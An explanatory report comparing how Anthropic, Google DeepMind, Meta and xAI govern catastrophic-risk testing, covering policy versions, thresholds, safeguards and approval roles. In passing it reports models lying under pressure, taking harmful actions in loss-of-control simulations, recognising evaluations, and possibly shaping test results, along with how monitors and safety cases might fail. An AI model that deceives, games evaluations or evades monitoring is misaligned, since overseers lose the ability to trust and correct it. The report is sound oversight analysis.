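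Alignment researchers check whether a model might act against its developers' intentions. Some of them, in a group called Alignment Stress-Testing, also look for flaws in Anthropic's arguments. In 2025, for example, the group wrote an internal review of the company's pilot sabotage report. Its members know more about the models than most outside reviewers do, but they work for the executives whose conclusions they criticise.

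The Safeguards team works on preventing misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection that it was planning for more dangerous models:

- limits on access, depending on who the customer is and what they need;
- classifiers that screen requests and answers as the model produces them;
- slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model;
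- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, including retraining the classifiers.

Staff also attack these protections to find out how well they work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It compared an automated system with bounties run from April to September, and declared the goal met on October 6, almost three months early. The comparison covered only the classifiers for biological weapons, and Anthropic assessed the result itself.

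Security staff protect the model's weights. Their 2024 plans included requiring more than one person to authorise access, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

### AI Safety Levels and the 2024 procedure

Anthropic used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, to match protections to danger. They resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. In the 2023 policy, an ASL could describe either a model or its protections, which was confusing. Since October 2024, the term has referred only to protections. ASL-2 was the standard for models below the more serious thresholds. ASL-3 set stricter standards for deployment and security.

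The October 2024 rewrite also changed how staff decided which level a model needed. The first policy relied on tests specified in advance, which the board had to approve. Anthropic found that its best tests changed too often for this to work, and that a fixed test could miss a new danger or set off a false alarm. Under the rewrite, staff had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was probably a better way to judge a model, but it gave outsiders no fixed score to check the company's conclusion against.

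A decision under the 2024 and 2025 versions went roughly as follows:

1. Staff tested the model and wrote a Capability Report on whether it had come too close to a threshold.
2. If they couldn't show that it hadn't, they assessed whether the stricter safeguards were ready and wrote a second report.
3. Colleagues and, in some cases, outside experts commented on the evidence.
4. The chief executive and the officer decided which standard the model needed and whether to deploy it.
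5. Before going ahead, they sent their decision and the reports to the board and the Trust.

If a model needed ASL-3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were. The board and the Trust had time to object before a launch, but Anthropic didn't need their approval.

### Claude Opus 4 and the move to ASL-3

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but they could no longer rule it out as they had for every earlier model.

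In one trial described in the system card, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The result made it hard to argue that the model was safely below the threshold, but it didn't prove that the model had crossed it, because a plan is much easier to produce than a weapon.

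Anthropic therefore applied the stricter standard as a precaution and continued to study whether the model needed it. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. Because the company had begun preparing the protections well before the launch, it didn't have to pause. The policy creates pressure to get such work done, and Anthropic counts this "forcing function" as one of the policy's successes. The Opus 4 launch supports that view, since the company had published its plans for ASL-3 seven months earlier and had the protections running in time for the launch.

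But Anthropic also relaxed two requirements shortly before it released Opus 4. On March 31, 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built a model at the level below. On May 14, eight days before the release, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised.

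Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable for this threat, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company changed the standard because of its analysis or because it couldn't meet the old one in time.

### What changed in 2026

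Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced much of this system. Anthropic still uses ASLs for its existing protections but no longer defines them for future models. It had found lists of required controls too rigid, so the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. At the threshold for automated AI research, for instance, a developer should be able to show that even its most privileged employees couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe.

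The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The industry recommendations, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone, include what developers should show about privileged employees. Anthropic's own plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for misconduct by people or models. Anthropic publishes more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they aren't "hard commitments".

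| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Sets safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with an overall case; gives the officer more duties |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold for state programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
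| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the general commitment to pause; adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gives the Trust powers over external review and a right to regular briefings |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
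| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold; limits who must receive full Risk Reports |

Subject experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it, but Amodei and the officer still make the final decision on whether it is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They must then send it "promptly" to the board and the Trust. The earlier policy required them to do this before going ahead with a deployment, so the two bodies are no longer guaranteed a chance to object in advance.

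The board and the Trust gained a power of approval in one situation. A company might admit that AI poses a high risk but argue that its own models add little, because competitors would create most of that risk anyway. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is a good place for a check, because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument tempting. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a "major" part, and the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy.

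The Trust is more independent than the board, which includes Amodei. The trustees hold no equity and are independent of management. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, which gives it influence over decisions that it doesn't approve directly.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the company's share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke's expertise in financial crises fits that description. The trustees would need technical advice to challenge Kaplan on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and under the policy their regular briefings come from Anthropic.

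### Did dropping the pause break a promise?

When Anthropic issued version 2.0 of the policy, it described its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 contains no such general commitment. Critics, including thezvi, treated the change as a breach of trust and a reason to doubt Anthropic's remaining promises.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to competition. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the latest models. Anthropic also argued in its announcement that tests often couldn't establish whether a model was dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. It preferred to admit this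 rather than reinterpret those requirements until they were easy to meet.

One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 has defended the change on different grounds, arguing that a commitment can be useful without being unbreakable. A company that would be embarrassed to fall short of a public standard has a reason to build the protections quickly, and the Opus 4 launch shows how that can work. But the embarrassment depends on people believing the company means what it has written, so each commitment that Anthropic removes when it becomes inconvenient makes the next one less effective.

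The old policy already allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. In version 3.0, the company wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while reckless ones move ahead, had "not yet arisen". This means it removed the commitment before it needed the exception.

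Anthropic was entitled to change a voluntary policy, and it published the new text. But it broke a promise in the ordinary sense, because it told people it would do something and then withdrew the commitment. Some of them may have acted on it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. The argument about competition may still be correct, but it is an argument for breaking the promise, and Anthropic could already have considered it when it made the promise in 2023.

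The policy retains a narrower commitment to delay, which applies in two cases. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It must also delay if all its competitors at that level have made such a case and it can't match their protections. Judging either condition requires knowledge of other companies' unreleased models and confidential security measures, which Anthropic will rarely have. In other circumstances, Anthropic's leaders can choose whether to pause.

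### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The threshold for automated AI research soon tested the new arrangement. A company meets it if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress runs at twice the normal rate and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a company would meet the threshold if it made that gain in one year. A company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall well short of this.

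In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that, to meet the threshold, progress would also have to be faster than the fastest sustained pace the company had seen before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that earlier pace was a ninefold gain a year, and that progress would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic doesn't count this as meeting the threshold, because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. The reasoning is sound, although Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer both judge whether the company has met the threshold and propose changes to it, which the board has to approve.

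Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR was less sure the July models were under the threshold, and calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards the threshold not having been met. At 1.97, small choices about how to measure progress could change whether the models met the threshold.

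On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true and reports finding no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

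Acting on a forecast makes sense here. Progress shows up in test results only after the research that produced it, so a company that waited for proof would act late. In a November 2 amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models.

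It isn't clear what the finding requires Anthropic to do. The policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic has concluded that the company as a whole has met it, but not that any particular model has. A strict reader could say the requirement doesn't apply yet, while someone reading for the policy's purpose could say it does. The officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

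On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, put the delay at six weeks and reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that period could grow.

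Amodei presented the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards rules he wants for the whole industry. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own. The delay is some evidence against that conclusion. It also differs from the pause promised in the old policy, which would have lasted until the required protections were in place. In November, the company's leaders decided whether to delay and for how long.

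### Lapses and how staff can report them

Anthropic has admitted to breaking or stretching its own rules. In October 2024, it disclosed late tests and weak elicitation. It also acknowledged replacing its autonomy test tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment. In another area, its tests weren't designed to show the safety margin it had promised, which was that a model would remain below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in training effort.

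Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that staff needed to track compliance better. The new version dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin because Anthropic didn't think anyone could yet measure such a margin with confidence. The change was honest about the state of the science, but it also meant that the company responded to missing some of its requirements partly by loosening them.

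The later failure of the biological weapons classifiers on contractor platforms was more serious because it involved a missing protection, not just a flawed test. Risk Reports must now cover notable temporary lapses like this as well as lasting changes to the safeguards.

Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously or under their own names. They can choose the officer or at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer as the recipient. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The updated reporting policy Anthropic published in March 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

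Anthropic promises to investigate each report and protect the person who made it from retaliation. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, it pays an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether Anthropic's decisions were right.

The board receives an update every quarter on all reports of possible breaches, including those that investigators couldn't substantiate. It must hear promptly about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic may also tell the public, but the policy doesn't require it to.

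## How does Google DeepMind run its Frontier Safety Framework?

Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models against defined levels of dangerous capability, and a forum called Launch Review approves each release. Unlike Anthropic's policy, which identifies the two people who make the final decision, Google's current framework names no person, team or committee, so outsiders have to work out the approval route from several documents.

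### Who does the work and who approves it

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, researchers identify risks, and other staff write policies, test models, build safeguards, review launches and watch for misuse afterwards. The researchers also develop some of the tests. In March 2025 they published a method for evaluating a model's ability to carry out each stage of a cyberattack.

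Another group, the Content Adversarial Red Team, looks for unexpected ways to misuse Google's models and products. It completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, but it also covers subjects such as child safety, so that figure is a poor measure of how much work goes into catastrophic risks.

Some of the senior people are known. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) lists Laurie Richardson as Google's vice-president for trust and safety and Helen King as Google DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility. King also signed the announcement of the framework's third version, with Four Flynn and Anca Dragan. In October 2026, Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's safety post about its new model. These signatures show who speaks publicly for the work, but not who runs the tests or whom those people report to.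 The framework gives no staff numbers or reporting lines.

Google has named five bodies with a part in reviewing or approving this work:

| Body | Role | When Google described it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Approves Google DeepMind's model releases | February 2026 |
| AGI Futures Council | Advises management and the board on long-term risks and opportunities | February 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council | Could approve responses to warnings; checked how staff applied the framework | February 2025 |
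| Responsibility and Safety Council | Could approve responses to warnings | February 2025 |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Could approve responses to warnings | February 2025 |

(AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The Futures Council includes members of Google's senior management and directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

The last three bodies come from the framework's second version. Since September 2025, Google has written only that the "appropriate governance function" decides. For a model release, that is probably Launch Review, but Google doesn't confirm this in the framework.

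### From a warning to a safety case

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, staff trace the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identify the minimum abilities it would need. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the process then runs as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations", giving the model the kinds of tools and computing power that users are likely to have.
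2. They check whether the model has reached an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below the critical level.
3. If it has, they judge how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan, usually built around stronger safeguards.
4. If the model has reached the critical level itself, they test its safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that those safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
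5. A governance body decides whether to accept the residual risk. The model can't go to outside users until it does.

The alert threshold is below the dangerous level to allow for progress between assessments. In a hypothetical case where a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and scores rise by about 10 points between assessments, an alert at 70 would give enough warning. If scores rose by 20 points instead, staff would have to lower the alert to 60.

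Version 3.1 also lets staff change the threshold after a model reaches it, if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Earlier versions suggested adding more assessments in that situation. Changing the threshold makes sense if a test has become too easy, as happened with some of OpenAI's biology tests. But the people who receive a warning can also decide it came too early, and the framework doesn't require them to publish the change.

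Updated models go through a lighter check first. Staff compare the new version with the last one they fully assessed, on measures such as size and general benchmark scores. They repeat the full assessment only if the model's gains in ability undermine the earlier reasons for accepting its risk.

Google DeepMind has also used a safety case to argue that a model isn't dangerous in the first place. In 2025, its researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Part of the argument was that a model would need to match the best humans at stealth and at understanding its own situation. Critics can challenge specific claims in an argument like this. For instance, if the model could manage with less stealth than the researchers assumed, that part of the case would fail.

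In a safety case, Google can also cite another developer's public model that is equally capable and has weaker safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Google's framework doesn't attach the conditions that OpenAI put on its similar clause, such as a public announcement. This comparison is a fair way to estimate the effect of one release, but not the total risk from all developers.

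### How the framework changed

| Version | Date | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | Makes Google DeepMind the third leading developer with a safety framework |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Sets levels for misuse and for models that undermine human control; names three councils |
| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Adds manipulation; extends safety cases to some internal use; stops naming the councils |
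| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Adds a lower tier of levels; raises security; merges misalignment with AI research |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) gave rough numbers for some levels. One cyber level covered models that cut the cost of serious attacks to a tenth or less. An AI research level covered models that substantially accelerate progress, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate.

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped both numbers. The cyber level now depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says Google sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Expected harm is closer to what matters than an attacker's costs, but Google doesn't define "severe", whereas OpenAI gives figures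 for casualties and economic damage. Outsiders therefore have less basis for checking Google's conclusions than they had under version 2.0.

Version 3.0 also removed a sentence saying that Google DeepMind might put deployment or further development on hold if the available safeguards weren't good enough. A governance body still has to accept the risk before an external release, so a hold on deployment remains possible, but the framework no longer mentions a hold on development.

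On the other hand, version 3.0 required review of more launches. Version 2.0 had required a governance body to approve the safety case only before general release. Version 3.0 required approval for external releases more broadly and, if a model had reached one of the AI research levels, for large-scale use inside Google. The internal requirement was an important addition because a model that can speed up AI research could do harm without being released.

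### What version 3.1 added

In April 2026, Google introduced tracked capability levels, which are meant to catch "significant" harm before it becomes "severe". A model that reaches one needs a residual risk assessment but not a full safety case. Of the two levels so far, one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it runs in.

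The second of these has nearly the same definition as a misalignment level in versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 3.0, Google called its misalignment levels "illustrative only" and set no rules for accepting the risk at those levels. Under version 3.1, once a model reaches the tracked level, staff must periodically assess the misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If that risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

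But Google also dropped a higher misalignment level, for models that could undermine human control even while their outputs were monitored. The company had no ready safeguard for such a model and had listed the problem as future work. The framework now has no separate level at which staff must conclude that monitoring has stopped working. This omission is significant because METR's test of Anthropic's monitors suggested that the monitors depend heavily on reading a model's plans.

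Google merged misalignment with AI research into one category. Treating them together makes sense because a model that does much of a company's research has many opportunities to undermine it. The category has two critical levels. A model reaches the first if Google has used it to substantially speed up AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

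Version 3.1 also recommends stronger security for models that reach a critical level for misuse. Google bases its standards on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and had previously recommended level 2 for these models. The new "Security Level 2+" adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. It can include background checks for staff with sensitive access, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

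However, Google can accept security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models.

### The assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on September 30, 2026, Google announced it would withhold the model from the public for now. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were selected cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who got access without the usual guardrails. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

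The framework allows a small first release like this. Staff can even skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if a governance body accepts the risk. Google can also publicly release a model above the critical level for cyberattacks if its safeguards are good enough. So neither the restricted release nor the later public one shows whether Argon had reached that level.

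Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, applies the framework to four areas:

| Area | Levels in the framework | What staff examined |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | One tracked, one critical | Both levels, outside tests, and whether the model recognised tests or did badly on purpose |
| Cyberattacks | One critical | The critical level, elicitation and outside tests |
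| Harmful manipulation | One critical, still exploratory | The critical level, elicitation and outside tests |
| AI research and misalignment | One tracked, two critical | Both kinds of level, plus broader assessments of research automation, loss of control and alignment |

Staff also tested the safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse, including how well they withstood jailbreaks. The chapter on misuse safeguards has no equivalent section on manipulation.

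Google reported that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. It also reported that some parts of the research were becoming automated, but that people were still involved. These findings suggest that the model was below both critical levels for AI research, because overall progress hadn't sped up much and no team's work was fully automated.

The first finding is more reassuring than the second, because people can remain involved in research that is moving dangerously fast, as METR pointed out about Anthropic's staff survey. But the first finding depends on what counts as "significant", and Google no longer gives a doubling as an example.

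The wording also affects how early Google would act. In version 2.0, a model reached the acceleration level if it "can or has been used" to speed up progress. Since version 3.0, a model reaches that level only if it has already been used that way. A forecast like the one Anthropic used in November 2026 therefore couldn't by itself put a Google model over the level, although it could lead staff to trigger an alert.

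Google can judge this level from information about its own progress as well as from test scores. It reasons that outsiders might try harder than its testers to get help with a weapon, but are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. The argument is sensible, and real progress is better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders mostly can't see that progress.

Misalignment became a much larger part of the assessment within a year. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google still called it an "exploratory area". The Argon report's chapter on loss of control, which covers misalignment and AI research, is more than twice as long as its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

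### The criticism of Google's governance

The governance section that Google added in version 3.1 is one paragraph long. It mentions clearly defined responsibilities, procedures for escalating problems, and legal, compliance and safety reviews, but gives no details. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on a blog by staff of the research organisation GovAI, calls the section thin. The author asks who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. The author welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security, but objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

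Google's progress report names Launch Review as the forum that approves models and describes separate reviews for the many products built on them. Its account of the forum doesn't list the members or explain how they settle disagreements. Many layers of review make it more likely that somebody will notice a problem, but outsiders can't tell from that alone whether that person could stop a launch.

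Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it balances safety with innovation. Every developer relies on judgement to some extent, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. Unlike at Google, however, the public knows which executives or officers at those two companies are responsible for the decision.

The GovAI post also criticises the vague role of outside experts, whom Google can involve "as needed". In practice, Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. Outsiders also tested Argon in all three areas of misuse. But the framework does not require Google to commission such tests or to seek outside review of its conclusions. Anthropic must seek such a review in at least a few cases.

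The post suggests that Google publish company-wide risk reports like Anthropic's. The Argon report includes some of the same material in its broader assessment of loss of control, but Google issued it for a single model. Google has released several models since September 2026, so an assessment of their combined risk would give outsiders information that separate reports can omit.

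## How do other American and Chinese developers assign this work?

Meta has a dedicated preparedness team and identifies two executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Microsoft and Amazon leave that decision to senior executives within governance programmes they already had. In its rules for accepting risk, xAI doesn't specify who decides. Chinese companies publish much less about catastrophic risk, and state rules make checking the content of models' output the main task of their safety staff.

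METR found accountability provisions in all twelve of the safety frameworks it compared, including those of the four American companies. A framework can evidently include such provisions without identifying anyone outsiders could hold responsible.

### Meta's preparedness team and the executives above it

Meta's current framework dates from April 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new version added loss of control to the existing risks of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced detailed public reports on the company's most advanced models.

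Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the main decisions to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They first rate the model as if it had no safeguards, and the rating determines which safeguards it needs. After staff have added and tested them, the executives consider the remaining risk and can approve the model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards.

It isn't clear whether the Chief AI Officer and the director both have to approve a deployment. One passage says that the Chief AI Officer "or" the director can approve it, which would let the director release a model alone. Another says that the director carries out deployments with the Chief AI Officer's approval, which would give the Chief AI Officer a veto over every release.

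Meta's *Alexandr Wang* page lists Wang as Chief AI Officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the models. He also supervises the director. Wang therefore has the authority to delay a launch, but he is judging his own division's work, much as Jared Kaplan does at Anthropic. Meta's internal governance staff periodically review its risk management, and its board oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't require approval from either before a release.

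Meta's planned reporting system has a similar weakness. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework anonymously, but every report will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the director. Anthropic, by contrast, sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member.

The people who do the assessments are easier to identify at Meta than at most companies. Meta's April and July 2026 reports list two groups as authors: the "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" in Superintelligence Labs, and an AI Security Team. Because preparedness and alignment share a team, some of the people who study a model's behaviour may also help decide how dangerous it is.

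### How Meta's rules for dangerous models changed

Meta rates a model "High" if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the company's threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill carrying out complex biological work. Meta can release a High model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Meta considers a model "Critical" if developing it further could itself contribute to a catastrophe, or if releasing it could "uniquely enable" one in a way that Meta can't prevent. Under its earlier framework, Meta would have stopped developing a Critical model. The new version allows development to continue if Meta has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". OpenAI's approach to Astra was similar, allowing work to continue under stricter security.

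Meta promises to prevent theft of or tampering with Critical models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Oddly, its security rule for High models has no such limit. Meta acknowledges that the security a Critical model needs could make it impossible for a large team to keep working on it, but a company under commercial pressure could use the qualification to accept weaker protection for its most dangerous models.

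### What Meta's three assessments found

| Model and date | Rating without safeguards | Rating with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | High for chemical and biological risks | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | High for chemical and biological risks; High not ruled out for cyberattacks | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder, October 2026 | High not ruled out for chemical and biological risks | Moderate or lower |

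The right-hand column doesn't show how comfortably a model met Meta's standard. Meta's rules don't allow it to release a High model until the residual risk is "moderate or lower", so every High model it releases will have that rating. Readers have to look at the tests to find the margin.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* reports that the model performed strongly in biology, and well above human experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would help someone acquire a weapon. The deployed system refused 98% of one set of hazardous biology questions and over 99% of a set about chemical agents. Meta also said it monitors for people who keep trying, but withheld the details to avoid weakening the monitoring.

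Meta's staff didn't fully assess whether Muse Spark could help a well-resourced group design a new kind of biological weapon. They considered this less relevant because people could use the model only through Meta's products, and they promised a full assessment when a later deployment called for one. In July, Meta opened version 1.1 to outside developers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) bases the model's High rating on two other outcomes, the spread of known weapons to less skilled people and the production of high-impact weapons by experts. The High rating already required safeguards, but safeguards built against known weapons might not be enough against a new one.

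Muse Spark was much weaker at hacking. It solved 65% of the exercises in Cybench, a common set of hacking challenges, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, Muse Spark solved none of the longer attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model could often carry out a single well-known technique but couldn't reliably combine several into a full attack.

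Three months later, version 1.1 solved 93% of the Cybench exercises. It still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at the longer scenarios, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out High, although it could have used the low score on the longer scenarios to argue that the model was below that level. Its conclusion was sensible given how fast the Cybench score had risen.

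Meta's tests for loss of control were harder to interpret. In one simulation, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 48% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. Meta still rated the risk "moderate or lower", mainly because the model lacked the abilities it would need to escape monitoring. Version 1.1 took harmful actions in 1% of trials. It might have become better behaved, but it also scored much higher on situational awareness, so it might have been better at recognising a test.

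Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. In Meta's own tests, the model's output mentioned that it might be being evaluated in about 20% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% from internal ones. Meta found that this affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Its staff acknowledged that these tests couldn't rule out the possibility that a sufficiently strategic model had made the whole set of results look credible.

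Meta announced its conclusions about Muse Spark on April 8, but the full report is dated April 28. It again published a shorter document first when it released Muse Wonder on October 12. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) links to a model card, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the company's promise of a full safety report "soon". Outsiders could therefore see the rating at launch but had to wait for much of the evidence.

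### xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, issued its current framework on June 30, 2026. xAI (2026) says the company will assign "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but gives no names or job titles for them. It also doesn't say who runs the tests. The section on accepting risk explains what the company will consider before a release, including the strength of the tests and a margin for error, but not whose judgement settles the matter.

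xAI's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company promises a full assessment at least once a year, and says it may also run smaller evaluations after events such as a model update or a serious incident. Before any public release, it must evaluate the model and find the risk acceptable. The thoroughness of these pre-release evaluations matters a lot because several models could come out between yearly assessments.

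xAI used to give outsiders more to check. In a framework from August 2025, it set a limit on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half its answers on MASK, a test of whether models tell the truth under pressure. That November, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 lied just under half the time. The limit was far too generous to show that a model was trustworthy, but anyone could compare the result with it. xAI (2025) still promised "quantitative thresholds" in the framework it issued on December 31. The June 2026 section on accepting risk refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving any numbers, so a reader can no longer make that comparison.

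Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although the company said it had done internal evaluations. xAI later published one.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a test of whether the model would help with twelve kinds of serious crime, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. That is a test of safeguards, not a capability evaluation.

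The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The grades reflect what companies disclose as well as what they do. xAI may have a capable assessment team that it doesn't describe, but outsiders have little evidence of one.

### Microsoft and Amazon use existing lines of authority

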